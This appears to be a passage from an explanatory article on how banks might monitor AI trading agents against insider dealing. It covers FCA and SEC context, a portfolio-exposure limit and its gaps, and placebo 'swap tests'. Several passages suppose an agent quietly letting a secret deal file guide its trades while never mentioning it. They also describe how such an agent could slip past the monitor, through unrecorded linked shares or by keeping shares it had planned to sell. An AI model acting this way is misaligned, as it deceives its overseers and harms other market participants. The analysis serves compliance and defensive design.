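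For now, American firms have to work from the older duty to maintain reasonable procedures against misuse of MNPI. Michael and colleagues note that courts judge what is reasonable partly by what other firms do, and the industry has not yet settled on a standard for AI. They see no clear sign that the current SEC has lost interest in enforcing the rules on procedures, though they acknowledge that some people might expect it to be less interested in new theories such as shadow trading.

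Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) published its expectations for AI agents in *Our approach to Agentic AI* (November 2026). Its rules could cover technology companies whose agents arrange loans or make investment decisions for consumers (Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026)). Firms that use agents, and their senior managers, keep all their existing obligations (Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026)). In October 2026, the FCA's chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, said that the pace of AI development was magnifying the risk of market abuse, which includes insider dealing.

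The FCA's detailed advice on secrets is in a separate note, *Inside information*, written for government departments and other public bodies. The note does not mention AI. It recommends that as few people as possible know the information, and warns that harmless facts can become inside information when combined. ACA Group applies this warning to an agent told to "prepare everything we know about this client", which might combine facts from systems on both sides of a barrier.

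### A limit on what the portfolio gains from the bid

Michael and colleagues suggest that firms ask whether their surveillance can detect AI-informed trades in securities connected to restricted information. One way to do this would be an outcome rule that limits how much the whole portfolio would gain if the bid became public.

A monitoring program would multiply each holding by its expected gain per dollar and add up the results. The table uses the invented prices from the takeover example.

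| Position | Amount | Gain per dollar | Estimated gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call options on the target | $2,000 | $13.00 | $26,000 |
| A competitor's shares | $1,000,000 | $0.03 | $30,000 |
| A fund that holds the target | $2,000,000 | $0.015 | $30,000 |
| Total | | | $86,000 |

If the limit were $50,000, the agent could hold any one of the positions but not all three. After buying the options, it could buy only $800,000 of the competitor's shares and none of the fund.

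The limit works only if the monitor's estimates are accurate. If a supplier's shares would rise by 10 per cent on the news but the monitor has no record of the link, the agent could buy $1.2 million of them and gain $120,000 with a measured exposure of zero. Such mistakes may be common, because a language model's similarity scores were poor predictors of which linked shares would rise after real takeovers. The estimates also have to cover more than one outcome, because a position that loses money if this client's bid succeeds might be very profitable if a rival bids more.

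The bank also needs a baseline for measuring the agent's exposure. If the portfolio already held 10,000 of the target's shares when the client first called, its exposure would be $120,000 before the agent had done anything. Forcing the agent to sell would make it trade the target's shares because of the bid. The bank could instead limit only increases in exposure, but the agent could then profit by keeping shares it had planned to sell.

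A second copy of the agent that never receives the deal file could provide a better comparison. If the copy sold the target's shares and the informed agent kept them, the monitor would see a difference of $120,000. But a bank that had such a copy could let it manage the portfolio instead.

False alarms are another problem. Suppose the bank has 40 live deals and ten portfolios, so it has 400 combinations to check. Ordinary trading changes each portfolio's exposure to each deal, with a standard deviation of $30,000 a month. If these changes follow a bell curve, a $50,000 limit would produce about 19 false alarms a month. A $90,000 limit would reduce that to about one every two months, but would let the agent take three-quarters of the forbidden profit without setting off an alarm.

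Finally, someone has to give the monitor the details of the bid, including the target's name and the likely price. The monitor then becomes another system that could leak them, which conflicts with the FCA's advice to keep the number of insiders small. The bank's control room already has the information, so it is the natural place to run the monitor.

The monitor's decisions could also reveal the secret. The FCA warns in its note that merely telling a journalist that an announcement is "market sensitive" is likely to cause speculation. An agent that knew nothing about the bid could likewise infer that there was sensitive news if the monitor refused its orders for several companies in one industry. The bank could avoid this by sending alarms only to the control room and letting the orders go through, but then it might have to reverse the trades later.

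A permanent limit would reveal nothing about any particular deal. For example, the bank could forbid its agent to hold any position that would gain more than $20,000 if one company's shares jumped by 30 per cent. That would allow about $67,000 of shares in each company, or about $1,500 of the options in the example. The monitor would not need information about the bid, but the limit would constrain the portfolio every day. It also would not cover linked companies unless the monitor estimated those links for the whole market.

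### Swap tests before deployment

Firms already have a simple way to test whether an agent can reach across a barrier. *Control 1.22* recommends placing a known document on one side and having an employee on the other side ask each agent about it. *Control 2.4*, the same guide's troubleshooting page, notes that the results can be ambiguous if both sides share some material. The document should therefore contain a fact that appears nowhere else.

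This tests whether an agent can access the document. An agent allowed to read it might pass a similar test by never mentioning the fact, while still letting it guide a trade. To detect that, the bank would need to run a swap test, giving the agent the real file in some runs and a placebo in others.

The number of runs needed depends on how small an effect the bank wants to find. The bank would need about 85 runs with each file to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the 21-point gap in the earlier example at the usual 5 per cent threshold, and about 1,500 with each file for a gap of 5 points. A 5-point gap could still be worth a lot of money if the agent places thousands of orders.

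The bank would also need suitable deal files. It could use past takeovers, but the model may remember how they ended, and then a placebo would not remove the information. Invented companies avoid that problem but lack the years of news and price data that real companies have. The best material may be the bank's own deals that became public after the model's training data ended, with market data cut off the day before each announcement.

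One test before deployment is not enough. iManage warns that an agent's behaviour can change overnight when a supplier updates the underlying model, so the bank would have to repeat the test after every update. An agent also changes between updates if it accumulates files and notes. After six months it may have a calendar, old emails and a list of the client's interests that the tested version lacked. The bank would need to copy the agent with its current memory, run the test on the copy and then delete the copy, so that the placebo files did not influence real trades.

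An agent that bought the same index fund with either file would still pass, but the exposure limit would count that purchase.
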